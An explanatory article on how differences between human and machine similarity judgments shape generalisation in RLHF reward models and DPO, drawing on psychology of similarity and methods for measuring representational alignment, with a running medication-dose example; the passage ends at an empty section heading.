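# Mismatch between human and machine similarity judgments in training from human feedback

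## Where do similarity judgments enter training from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Usually, a person reads two answers from a language model and marks the better one, and a training program then adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. People can't mark every answer a model might give, so the training has to extend each mark to answers nobody has read, using some measure of which answers are similar. The overseer, the person who gave the mark, may judge similarity differently.

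Suppose a parent asks a medical chatbot how much of a drug to give a child. One reply is "Give 0.5 mg once a day, with food" and another is "Give 5 mg once a day, with food". The replies differ by only two characters, and they are near-duplicates whether compared by spelling or by general topic. A doctor would consider them very different because one dose is ten times the other. People also confuse such doses. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) warns in its list of error-prone dose designations against writing ".5 mg" without the leading zero, because a reader who misses the decimal point will read it as 5 mg. The trade article *Medication errors wake up call not to be ignored* mentions an infant who died after receiving 5 mg of morphine when the intended dose was ".5 mg".

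### Turning likeness into numbers

A similarity judgment is an answer, from a person or a machine, to the question of how alike two things are, or which of several are most alike. A machine usually gets its answer from an embedding: a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that stands for a text or an image. Once two texts are lists of numbers, a program can compute how far apart they lie. As Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, point out, search engines and recommendation systems rest on such comparisons. The common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

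$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

A toy embedding shows how much similarity depends on the weight each number gets. Suppose the first number tracks the topic of a reply and the second its dose, so that the two replies become (10, 0.5) and (10, 5). Their cosine similarity is about 0.92. Multiplying the dose number by ten gives (10, 5) and (10, 50), and the similarity drops to about 0.61. Both versions contain the dose, but a change of dose moves a reply ten times as far in the second. The numbers in real embeddings seldom have such plain meanings, but real embeddings can also contain information that has little effect on similarity.

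People's judgments can take the same form. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, describe multidimensional scaling, a technique from psychology that uses people's similarity judgments to place items in a space, with more similar items closer together. Raters use numerical scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. Researchers often avoid this problem by asking triplet questions, which require only a comparison. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, ask raters whether word A or word B is closer in meaning to word C. To get a language model's answer from its embeddings, they compute the cosine similarity of A to C and of B to C and choose the word with the higher similarity. Triplet questions can still be ambiguous. *Jointly Learning Multiple Measures of Similarities from Triplet Comparisons*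 (2015) gives the example of a bird that resembles one of the other two items in the triplet if the rater looks at its head, and the other if the rater looks at its back.

A kernel is a function $k(a,b)$ that returns the similarity of any two inputs, and kernel methods use it to predict a value for a new input from the known values of old ones. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, explain that these methods suit this subject because they need only a table of similarities between pairs, not the embeddings themselves. A researcher can therefore fill in the table from a machine's embeddings or from people's answers, run the same prediction on both, and compare the results.

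### From preference pairs to a trained model

A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but nobody has such a test for kindness of tone or clarity of explanation. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers cannot write down an exact formula for what people want from a model's output, so they use preference data as a stand-in. This data is made up of preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs, normally replies to the same prompt, with a label for the one the overseer prefers.

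A reward model turns many such pairs into a scoring rule. It is a model, often itself built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number $r$. Its training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, under which the chance that an overseer prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the overseers' recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each choice.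 A pair adds about 0.05 to this loss if the preferred reply leads by 3, and about 3.05 if it trails by 3. In the second case, training adjusts the scores strongly towards reversing the order.

The formula has no term for how similar replies A and B are. Similarity enters instead through the person who supplies the label and the network that computes the scores.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the RLHF procedure in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of replies from it, collect overseers' labels and fit a reward model. Finally they train the language model by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, to produce replies with high scores, while a penalty holds it near its starting point:

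$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a reply. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the probabilities of $\pi$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on replies roughly like those it was fitted to.

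Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same paper introduced, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. The step that makes this possible is short. For any reward, the model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible reply, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and a developer can compute the loss from the language model's own probabilities. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly on the pairs where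 the model's current ordering is most wrong.

### Where "closer" does its work

The overseer has to tell two outputs apart before preferring one. That is easy with two different poems and harder with the dosage replies, where a tired or untrained reader may skim past the decimal point. Close calls are common. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on the subject, shows two nearly identical ChatGPT answers presented side by side for a user to choose between. Some interfaces allow a tie, but the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work had no midpoint and forced the overseer to favor one output. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, uses the common scheme in which a label of 0 or 1 identifies the preferred item and 0.5 means that the overseer likes both equally. A 0.5 label doesn't show whether the overseer found the difference unimportant or never noticed it, and in both cases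 it pulls the two outputs' scores together.

The reward model then has to extend the label to outputs that nobody compared. Lambert describes the standard reward model as predicting the probability that a text was "close to" a preferred text from the training comparisons. A simple kernel method shows how this closeness affects scores. Suppose the overseer has given the 0.5 mg reply a score of 10, on a scale where 0 means no information either way, and that this is the only label. If each item's similarity to itself is 1, the predicted score of a new reply is its similarity to the labelled one times 10. If the machine's kernel gives the two dosage replies a similarity of 0.95, the 5 mg reply gets a score of 9.5. With a doctor's kernel, where the similarity is perhaps 0.1, it gets a score of 1, which is close to no information.

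Wynn and her co-authors describe a case in which a label for one act should also affect how the robot treats others. A household robot steals some candy and its owner penalises it. The owner wants the robot to avoid other acts the owner considers similarly harmful, without having to watch for and punish each one. Whether it does depends on which acts are close to the theft in the robot's representation. If that representation groups acts by the objects involved, the robot might learn to avoid buying candy but not to avoid stealing a purse.

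Reward models for language seldom use an explicit kernel, but their usual design contains something close to one. The reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a 2025 paper on a set of human preference data, are typical. They start from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and add a layer that converts the hidden representation at the end of a reply into one score. If that layer is linear, the scores of two replies can differ by at most the distance between their hidden representations times the length of the layer's weight vector, so replies with very similar representations must get nearly the same score. But training adjusts the whole network, including the hidden representations, and enough pairs in which the preference depends on a dose could push such replies apart. The supply of pairs therefore matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning,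 says that the choice of who or what supplies the labels determines which distinctions a reward model can learn, and that the comparisons leave its scores underdetermined outside the range of its data. Some newer reward models write a critique of the reply before scoring it, so the critique can at least mention a tenfold difference in dose. In DPO, the language model itself generalizes from the labelled pairs, since the weights that make one reply more probable also shape its other replies.

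Some training objectives are explicitly defined as distances. A simple example is a thermostat that is rewarded whenever the room is within two degrees of its setting, which works because everyone measures temperature the same way. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between texts. A developer might reward a medical chatbot for replies whose embeddings are close to that of a doctor's reference answer. If the reference says 0.5 mg and the embedding gives doses little weight, a reply that says 5 mg gets nearly the maximum reward. A related approach assumes that the overseer always prefers whichever item is nearer to an imagined best item, called the ideal point. The RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model also measures a distance, but between two models rather than two replies. Shifting probability from the 0.5 mg reply to the 5 mg reply therefore has the same effect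 on the penalty as shifting it to a harmless rewording, if the starting model gave the rewording and the 5 mg reply equal probability.

Similarity judgments also enter when someone has to decide whether two explanations match, such as a model's and a doctor's reasons for recommending a dose. "The dose is low because the patient is a child" and "the dose is low because the patient's kidneys are weak" share most of their words and lead to the same prescription, but the first reason stops applying once the patient grows up. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre and those who put the Sun there. The two groups predicted much the same positions for the planets but would have given quite different reasons for them. A judge will call their accounts similar when comparing the predictions, but not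 when comparing the structure of the heavens.

### Two neighbouring problems

Disagreement about values is different from disagreement about similarity. Two doctors can both see the dosage replies as very different and still disagree about whether a higher dose is worth its risks. Oktar and his co-authors call this divergence, a difference in how two agents judge the same thing, and distinguish it from misalignment, a difference in how they represent it. Representational alignment is the degree to which two agents represent things the same way. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the agents' similarity judgments over the same items.

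In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) use "objective mismatch" for the gap that arises when developers assume that a better score from the reward model means a better-behaved system. This differs from a mismatch in similarity judgments because it can arise even when overseer and machine agree about which replies are alike.

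## What do people judge when they call two things similar?

A doctor and a proofreader could disagree about how alike the two dosage replies are without either being wrong. Psychologists have offered several accounts of how people judge similarity. The accounts differ mainly over whether similarity behaves like a distance, as it does in an embedding.

### Similarity as distance

The psychologist Roger Shepard gave the best-known account of this kind in 1987. He wanted to explain generalization: once a person or an animal has learned that one thing has some consequence, how readily do they expect the same of another? Shepard placed items in a space by multidimensional scaling, so the distances came from his subjects' own responses and not from physical measurements such as wavelength. Generalization then fell roughly exponentially with distance:

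$$g(d)=e^{-kd}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two items and $k$ sets how fast generalization falls with distance. Each extra unit of distance multiplies generalization by the same factor, so if one unit halves it, two units reduce it to a quarter and three to an eighth.

Shepard also derived the curve. Suppose someone falls ill after eating a mushroom. They assume that the mushroom belongs to some region of the space in which everything causes illness, but they don't know where the region lies or how big it is. On a single dimension, a region of length $s$ that contains the first mushroom also contains a second one at distance $d$ with probability $1-d/s$, provided that $s$ is larger than $d$. Averaging over the possible lengths gives

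$$g(d)=\int_d^\infty p(s)\left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right)ds$$

If $p(s)=k^2 s\,e^{-ks}$, which makes very short and very long regions unlikely, the integral equals $e^{-kd}$. This result applies to learning from one example. The person would learn more about the region from a second poisonous mushroom, which would change the shape of the predicted curve.

### Human judgments that break the rules of distance

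In mathematics, a distance $\delta$ has to obey three axioms:

$$\delta(a,b)\ge\delta(a,a)=0 \qquad\text{(minimality)}$$

$$\delta(a,b)=\delta(b,a) \qquad\text{(symmetry)}$$

$$\delta(a,b)+\delta(b,c)\ge\delta(a,c) \qquad\text{(triangle inequality)}$$

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that human judgments fit none of the metric axioms comfortably. Minimality implies that everything is equally similar to itself, and at least as similar to itself as to anything else. Yet in some recognition experiments, people mistake an item for another more often than they identify it correctly. This counts against minimality only if confusing two things measures their similarity, and Tversky called the axiom "somewhat problematic".

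Tversky's evidence against symmetry is stronger. He asked 69 Israeli students which of two phrases they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. That could be a habit of speech, so he also had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. On average, ratings were higher when the more prominent country came second. He found a similar asymmetry when he flashed pairs of letters on a screen and asked people whether the two were identical. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the letter they were checking was contained in the reference letter, as F is in E, and 12.4% of the time when it was the other way round. The gap is modest, and he still thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many settings.

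Tversky argued against the triangle inequality with an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

An embedding compared by cosine similarity can't reproduce these patterns. The cosine of two vectors is the same in either order, and every vector has a similarity of 1 to itself. The angles between vectors also obey the triangle inequality. If Jamaica and Cuba have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and so do Cuba and Russia, then Jamaica and Russia must have a similarity of at least 0.62. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats Tversky's criticism as directly relevant to AI systems that represent information as vectors.

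### Shared and distinctive features

Tversky proposed to drop the space and describe each item as a set of features. In his contrast model, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the feature sets of the two items. The function $f$ measures how salient a set of features is. Shared features raise similarity, and features that only one item has lower it. The weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task.

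Asymmetry follows if people attend more to the item they are asked about than to the one they compare it with, so that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Suppose North Korea and China share features worth 5, North Korea's own features are worth 2, and China's are worth 6 because the students know more about it. With $\theta=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$, the similarity of North Korea to China is $5-1-1.5=2.5$, and the similarity of China to North Korea is $5-3-0.5=1.5$.

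To test the model on richer material, Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, from buses to sleds, and had 40 others list each vehicle's features. The listed features predicted the ratings well, with a correlation of 0.87 once he accounted for how many people had mentioned each feature.

The model also predicts that "more similar" and "more different" need not be opposites. They usually nearly are. For one set of 21 pairs of countries, similarity and difference ratings had a correlation of −0.98. But if people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference, a pair with many shared and many distinctive features can be judged both more similar and more different than a pair with few of either. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs was more similar, and 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal.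 He asked another group which pair was more different, and 70% also chose the two Germanys.

Similarity judgments also depend on which other items are on offer. When Tversky asked students which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Tversky's explanation was that Norway and Sweden form an obvious pair, which leaves Austria with Hungary and makes the features those two share more salient. Some of the change may be vote-splitting, since Sweden and Norway together still drew 40%. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared when people ranked all the countries and could place both Nordic countries high. The shift in the Austrian case was unusually large, compared with an average of 9 percentage points over all 20 such comparisons.

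### Similar in what respect?

The contrast model needs a list of features and a measure of their salience, but supplies neither. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already argued that the items themselves couldn't supply them. *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), the French translation of an essay first published in 1970, argues that if two things are more similar the more properties they share, then every pair is equally similar. Suppose that having a property just means belonging to some class of things. In a world of three objects, any two of them belong together to exactly two classes: the class of those two and the class of all three. In a world of $n$ objects, any two share $2^{n-2}$ properties.

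Some properties therefore have to count for more than others, and Goodman held that the weighting depends on who is comparing and why. A bystander at an airport may sort luggage by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about weight and the owner about destination. In his other example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The first two seem most alike, but not to a thirsty person who knows that one of the colourless liquids is hydrochloric acid and the red one is water with vegetable dye.

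Goodman applied the same reasoning to prediction. Any new point on a graph resembles the earlier points in some way, because some curve runs through the new point and all the earlier ones. Preference labels likewise fit many ways of scoring unseen replies, and the rule "treat similar replies alike" doesn't determine which to use.

He thought similarity judgments were clear enough once the setting fixes what matters, and he didn't conclude that people should stop making them. He doubted that they could be carried from one setting to another, and he extended that doubt to psychologists' maps of colours and tones. He thought a laboratory procedure creates a measure of similarity instead of uncovering an existing one. Even musical pitch can be ordered in more than one way, though it seems to run along a single line from low to high. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the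 C an octave above, but people hear the two Cs as alike. Ku and colleagues report that people's similarity ratings for tones fall as the interval widens and then rise again at the octave.

### Keeping the space and changing the weights

Robert Nosofsky's answer, in 1986, was to keep the space but let attention stretch some of its dimensions and shrink others. In a simple version of his model, the distance between items $i$ and $j$ is a weighted sum of their differences on each dimension $m$, and similarity falls exponentially with it, as in Shepard's law:

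$$d_{ij}=\sum_m w_m\,|x_{im}-x_{jm}| \qquad s_{ij}=e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

The weights $w_m$ add up to 1 and change with the task. The number $c$ sets how sharply similarity drops.

The dosage replies show how the weights affect similarity. Suppose the 0.5 mg and 5 mg replies differ by 3 units in dose and 0.2 in wording, while the 0.5 mg reply and a harmless paraphrase of it differ by 0 in dose and 2 in wording. With $c = 1$, a proofreader who puts 0.1 of the weight on dose and 0.9 on wording gets a similarity of 0.62 for the two doses and 0.17 for the paraphrase. A doctor with the opposite weights gets 0.07 and 0.82. They use the same space but disagree about which reply is nearly a duplicate of the 0.5 mg reply.

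Weights that can take any value could fit almost any result, so the test is whether one space can predict results in several tasks. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky built a space for 16 items from the mistakes people made when identifying them, then used it to predict how people would sort the same items in four categorization tasks. The predictions were accurate only if he assumed that attention changed the similarities from one task to the next. Nosofsky and Johansen later described similarity as a context-dependent relation, and allowed the overall sensitivity $c$ to vary as well.

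Reweighting explains the Jamaica and Russia example, since a person can compare one pair of countries by geography and the next by politics. It doesn't by itself explain asymmetry, because for any fixed set of weights, the distance from $i$ to $j$ equals the distance from $j$ to $i$.

### A test with image models

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built reweighting into the comparison of machine embeddings. They used a large set of human choices among photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. For each choice, a participant saw one photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each choice into odd-one-out questions about the two picked images and one unpicked image, with the central photograph as context. The model had to identify the unpicked image, and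 its odd-one-out accuracy is the share of questions it answered correctly.

Their formula for the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ is

$$s_{i,j|c}=\tilde{x}_i^{\top}A_c\,\tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are the images' embeddings, adjusted and scaled to length 1, and $A_c$ is a matrix that a small network computes from the context image. If $A_c$ were the identity matrix, the formula would give ordinary cosine similarity. Training moves it away from the identity, so that some directions in the embedding count for more in one context than in another. Nosofsky's weights apply to a fixed list of dimensions, whereas this matrix can emphasize any direction at all.

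One question involves pictures of a canoe, a dog and a horse-drawn cart, with a photograph of a deer as context. The human choice for the odd one out was the canoe, since the other two pictures contain animals, and the context-sensitive model gives the same answer. A version of the model without context picks the dog, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles.

Born and colleagues tested the method on six image models. It raised odd-one-out accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points over the version without context, for example from about 60% to 69%, where guessing would give 33%. Their summary reports a relative improvement of up to 15%, although their full results include two of about 17%. Some gain was to be expected because the participants were judging likeness to the central photograph, which the version without context had no access to. The researchers also inferred the odd one out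 rather than asking participants to choose it. They assumed that two images picked for their likeness to the central photograph are also more like each other than like the rejected image, and they list this among the study's limitations. Because $A_c$ is symmetric, the method also leaves out the asymmetries that Tversky found.

### Differences between people

Only one participant answered each of those questions, so the study can't separate the effect of context from differences between people. Tversky mentioned that people may weight the same features differently. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*. Eight people each spent 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs, placing similar ones close together. The researchers compared the arrangements with DreamSim, a model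 trained on the pooled similarity judgments of many people. DreamSim's similarities had an average rank correlation of 0.245 with an individual's, where 1 means the same ordering of all pairs and 0 means no relation.

They then fitted a separate set of weights on DreamSim's 1,792 dimensions for each person and tested it on photographs left out of the fitting. The correlation rose for all eight, to an average of 0.314. The personalized models also reproduced much of the pattern of who agreed with whom, which suggests that they picked up real differences between the eight people, though some of the rise could have come from fitting to the arrangement task. Most of the variation remained unexplained. The figures don't show how much of the remainder is individual taste that the weights missed and how much is inconsistency in placing 100 pictures by hand.

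### What this means for an overseer

People have no single standard of similarity for a model to match. A developer measuring how alike people find the two dosage replies has to choose whom to ask and what to ask them, and both choices affect the result, as do the other replies in the batch. Tversky found that people rated neighbouring European countries as more similar when the list also included pairs from the Americas, because being European then distinguished some countries on the list from others. Similarly, raters who see the dosage replies among recipes and travel tips may find them much alike, since both give medical advice. If the batch instead held twenty other replies about the same drug, the difference in dose would stand out.

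Preference labels also depend on which differences the overseer weighs most, although nobody asks the overseer about similarity. An overseer asked "Which reply is better?" has to decide which differences matter, while one asked "Which reply would be safer to send to a parent?" will give nearly all the weight to the dose. A reward model trained on answers to the first question gets the labels but not how the overseer weighed the differences. Two overseers can also give the same label for different reasons, and they would then want it extended to different replies.

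## How is agreement between human and machine similarity measured?

To find out whether an overseer and a model agree about the two dosage replies, a researcher needs comparable judgments from both on the same items. The 2023 survey of representational alignment by Muttenthaler and colleagues breaks most such studies into five choices: the items, the two systems, the measurement taken from each system, the method for turning measurements into embeddings or a similarity matrix (a table of the similarity between every pair of items), and the function that computes the final score.

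The choice of items alone can change the measured agreement. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together, so a person who groups animals by shape and a model that groups them by texture will seem to agree. They would disagree about a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which the person would group with cats and the model with elephants. Similarly, if every reply with a different dose also had different wording, a model that ignored doses could still match a doctor's judgments.

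### Collecting people's judgments

The most direct method is to show a person two items at a time and ask for a similarity rating. The number of ratings grows quickly. A set of $n$ items has $(n^2-n)/2$ pairs, so 10 items need 45 ratings and 100 need 4,950 (Kriegeskorte and Mur, 2012, *Inverse MDS*). According to *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database*, a paper on pictures of rocks, a person might need 5 to 10 minutes to rate the 66 pairs among 12 items. At that pace, 100 items would take roughly 6 to 12 hours. Raters get tired, and the way they use the rating scale can drift when they no longer see their earlier ratings. But because each pair is rated independently, this method can record judgments that could not be represented as distances between points on a map.

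Using triplets removes the rating scale but requires more questions. A triplet question can be anchored ("Is A closer to B or to C?") or ask for the odd one out. The two formats yield different information, although *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes them as equivalent. Someone who picks C as the odd one out judges A and B to be the closest pair. That answer implies that A is closer to B than to C and that B is closer to A than to C, but it doesn't show whether C is closer to A or B.

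| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of every pair | 45 | 1,225 | 4,950 |
| Every odd-one-out question | 120 | 19,600 | 161,700 |
| Every anchored triplet question | 360 | 58,800 | 485,100 |
| Placements in one screen arrangement | 10 | 50 | 100 |

In practice researchers ask only a sample of the triplets. THINGS, a widely used collection of photographs, covers 1,854 kinds of object, which make about 1.06 billion triplets. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, use a set of 1.46 million odd-one-out answers from 5,301 online workers, or about one answer for every 700 possible triplets. A sample can be enough because researchers can fit an embedding to the answers and use it to predict the rest. The fitting assumes that people choose $a$ and $b$ as the closest pair among $i$, $j$ and $k$ with probability

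$$P(a,b)=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

where $S$ is the similarity of two items in the embedding. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives the most similar pair a 67% chance. The formula belongs to the same family as the Bradley-Terry model, but it predicts judgments of likeness instead of preferences.

Li and colleagues instead present two pairs, which may be words, pictures or a mixture, and ask which pair is more alike. Because the two pairs need not share an item, the answers can show whether the gap between two dosage replies seems larger than the gap between two recipes, which an anchored triplet can't do. The drawback is again the number of possible questions, which exceeds 12 million for 100 items.

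Arranging items by likeness on a screen is much faster, because every placement sets the distance to all the items already there. But a flat screen can't represent every set of distances. For example, four items that all differ equally from one another would have to sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. Kriegeskorte and Mur therefore have people arrange the whole set once and then arrange smaller groups, which a program selects to collect more evidence about the pairs with the least evidence so far. They tested this on four people with 12 simple shapes. The results from two sessions a few days apart correlated at 0.93, and correlations with two slower methods were between 0.85 and 0.89.

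A single arrangement measures the distances between similar items poorly. A placement error of about 5 millimetres hardly affects the distance between two items 200 millimetres apart, but it can double the distance between two items that should be 5 millimetres apart. If the set contains faces and furniture, the person may crowd all the faces into a corner, where their relative positions will be mostly error. The follow-up arrangements let the person spread the faces over the whole screen, but they also change the context, which Tversky showed can change similarity judgments.

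### Getting a model's answers

Once a researcher has a model's embeddings, finding the model's answers takes almost no computation. For an odd-one-out question, the two items whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity form a pair, and the model's answer is the remaining item. The researcher still has to choose which layer's embeddings to use, because each layer of a neural network computes a new representation and different layers can give different answers. For image classifiers, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) tried two of the last layers and reported the better result.

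Outsiders can't access the embeddings of many commercial models, so researchers ask these models the same questions they ask people. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked language models to rate the relatedness of two words from 0 to 100. The models rated all 4,489 ordered pairs of 67 words, including each word paired with itself. Eight people had already used a slider to rate the 2,211 pairs of different words, ignoring order. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* used triplets instead and collected 35,000 answers from each of 77 models.

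Measured agreement depends partly on how researchers prompt the model. Ogg and colleagues at first gave the models invented identities, such as "Ms. Olson", to imitate a group of participants. When they removed the names, the correlation between GPT-3.5's judgments and people's rose from 0.46 to 0.52.

Asking a model how similar two texts are and comparing its embeddings of them also measure different things. A language model might answer that 0.5 mg and 5 mg are very different doses and still have nearly identical embeddings for two replies that give those doses. A typical reward model computes its score from a hidden representation, so its embeddings are probably the better guide to how it will generalize from a label. If a reward model writes a critique before scoring, its answers could matter more.

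### Scoring the agreement

A small example shows what the common scores measure. Let A be the reply "Give 0.5 mg once a day, with food", B a paraphrase of it, C the 5 mg reply and D a reply about another drug. Suppose a doctor and a model order the six distances like this, with 1 for the closest pair:

| | AB | AC | BC | CD | AD | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
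| Model | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The doctor and the model differ only on pairs AB and AC. The reply closest to A is its paraphrase for the doctor and the one with the tenfold dose for the model.

Triplet agreement is the share of anchored triplet questions that a human and a machine answer the same way. Four items allow 12 such questions. The doctor and the model differ only on whether A is closer to B or to C, so their agreement is 11/12, or about 92%, compared with 50% on average for guessing.

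The model's odd-one-out accuracy is 3/4, compared with 1/3 for guessing. It matches the human choice in the three triplets that include D, where both leave out D. Its one error is on the triplet of A, B and C, where it pairs A with C and leaves out B, the paraphrase.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the whole similarity matrices by computing a correlation between their entries. Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the entries. If no two entries are equal, it is

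$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. In the example $m$ is 6 and two pairs are each off by one rank, so $\rho=1-12/210=0.94$. Using ranks has the advantage that a person who spreads items widely and a model whose similarities all lie between 0.8 and 0.9 can still agree perfectly. The disadvantage is that the score doesn't show whether the model sees a gap as large or small, only where it falls in the order.

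A correlation of 0.94 would normally count as excellent agreement, yet the model is wrong about which reply is closest to A. RSA gives the same score if the model orders AB and AC correctly but swaps the two largest distances, AD and BD:

| Score | Guessing | Model swaps AB and AC | Model swaps AD and BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Triplet agreement | 1/2 | 11/12 | 11/12 |
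| Odd-one-out accuracy | 1/3 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Items with the correct nearest neighbour | 1/3 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

A developer who wants to extend a label on the 0.5 mg reply would care much more about the first swap. Odd-one-out accuracy reflects that swap because each answer depends only on the closest pair in the triplet.

Procrustes comparison works on points instead of pairs. It rotates and, if necessary, reflects one set of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures how well they match:

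$$\min_{M}\ \|X-YM\|^2$$

Here each row of $X$ and $Y$ is one item's position in each of the two spaces, and $M$ may be any rotation or reflection. Neither changes the distances between items, so any remaining difference is one of shape. The researcher first has to turn people's judgments into a map of points, for example by multidimensional scaling, and the map may be only approximate. No flat map could reproduce the doctor's six numbers as exact distances, because AB, AC, BC, AD and BD force all four items onto one line, where C and D would be 3 apart instead of 4.

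If $M$ may also stretch and shear the space, the comparison becomes linear regression, which is less strict. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues gives the example of one system that uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another that does the reverse. Regression would rate the two as identical, because it can recover either signal from either system, while RSA would rate them as very different. For the medical chatbot, signal A could be the wording and signal B the dose. A developer would want both scores, because a high regression score would mean that the dose is available for training to use, and a low RSA score would mean that it has little effect on similarity so far.

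### How high could the score be?

People disagree with one another, so no model can match every answer. The best score a model could reach is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it for the THINGS photographs, researchers collected 25 odd-one-out answers for each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets. Some triplets are easy, such as cat, dog and candelabra, but people's answers vary for others, such as knife, table and candelabra. If 15 of 25 people pick the table, a model does best by always picking the table, which is right 60% of the time. From the repeated answers, the researchers estimated the ceiling for odd-one-out accuracy at 67.2%, give or take about one percentage point.

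An accuracy of 50% is about halfway between guessing (33.3%) and the ceiling (67.2%), so it is better than it looks against 100%. But the ceiling applies only to one set of questions and one group of people. It also tends to be overestimated when few responses are collected per question, because chance then accounts for part of the most common answer's lead.

Li and colleagues measure disagreement for each comparison separately. If a share $p$ of people choose the second pair, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 0.25, when they split evenly. Neither this variance nor the ceiling distinguishes careless answers from consistent differences between people, but asking each person the same questions again would help to do so. If a doctor gives the same answer every time, a model trained on that doctor's feedback could in principle match it, even if the hospital's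 doctors disagree with each other.

### What would chance produce?

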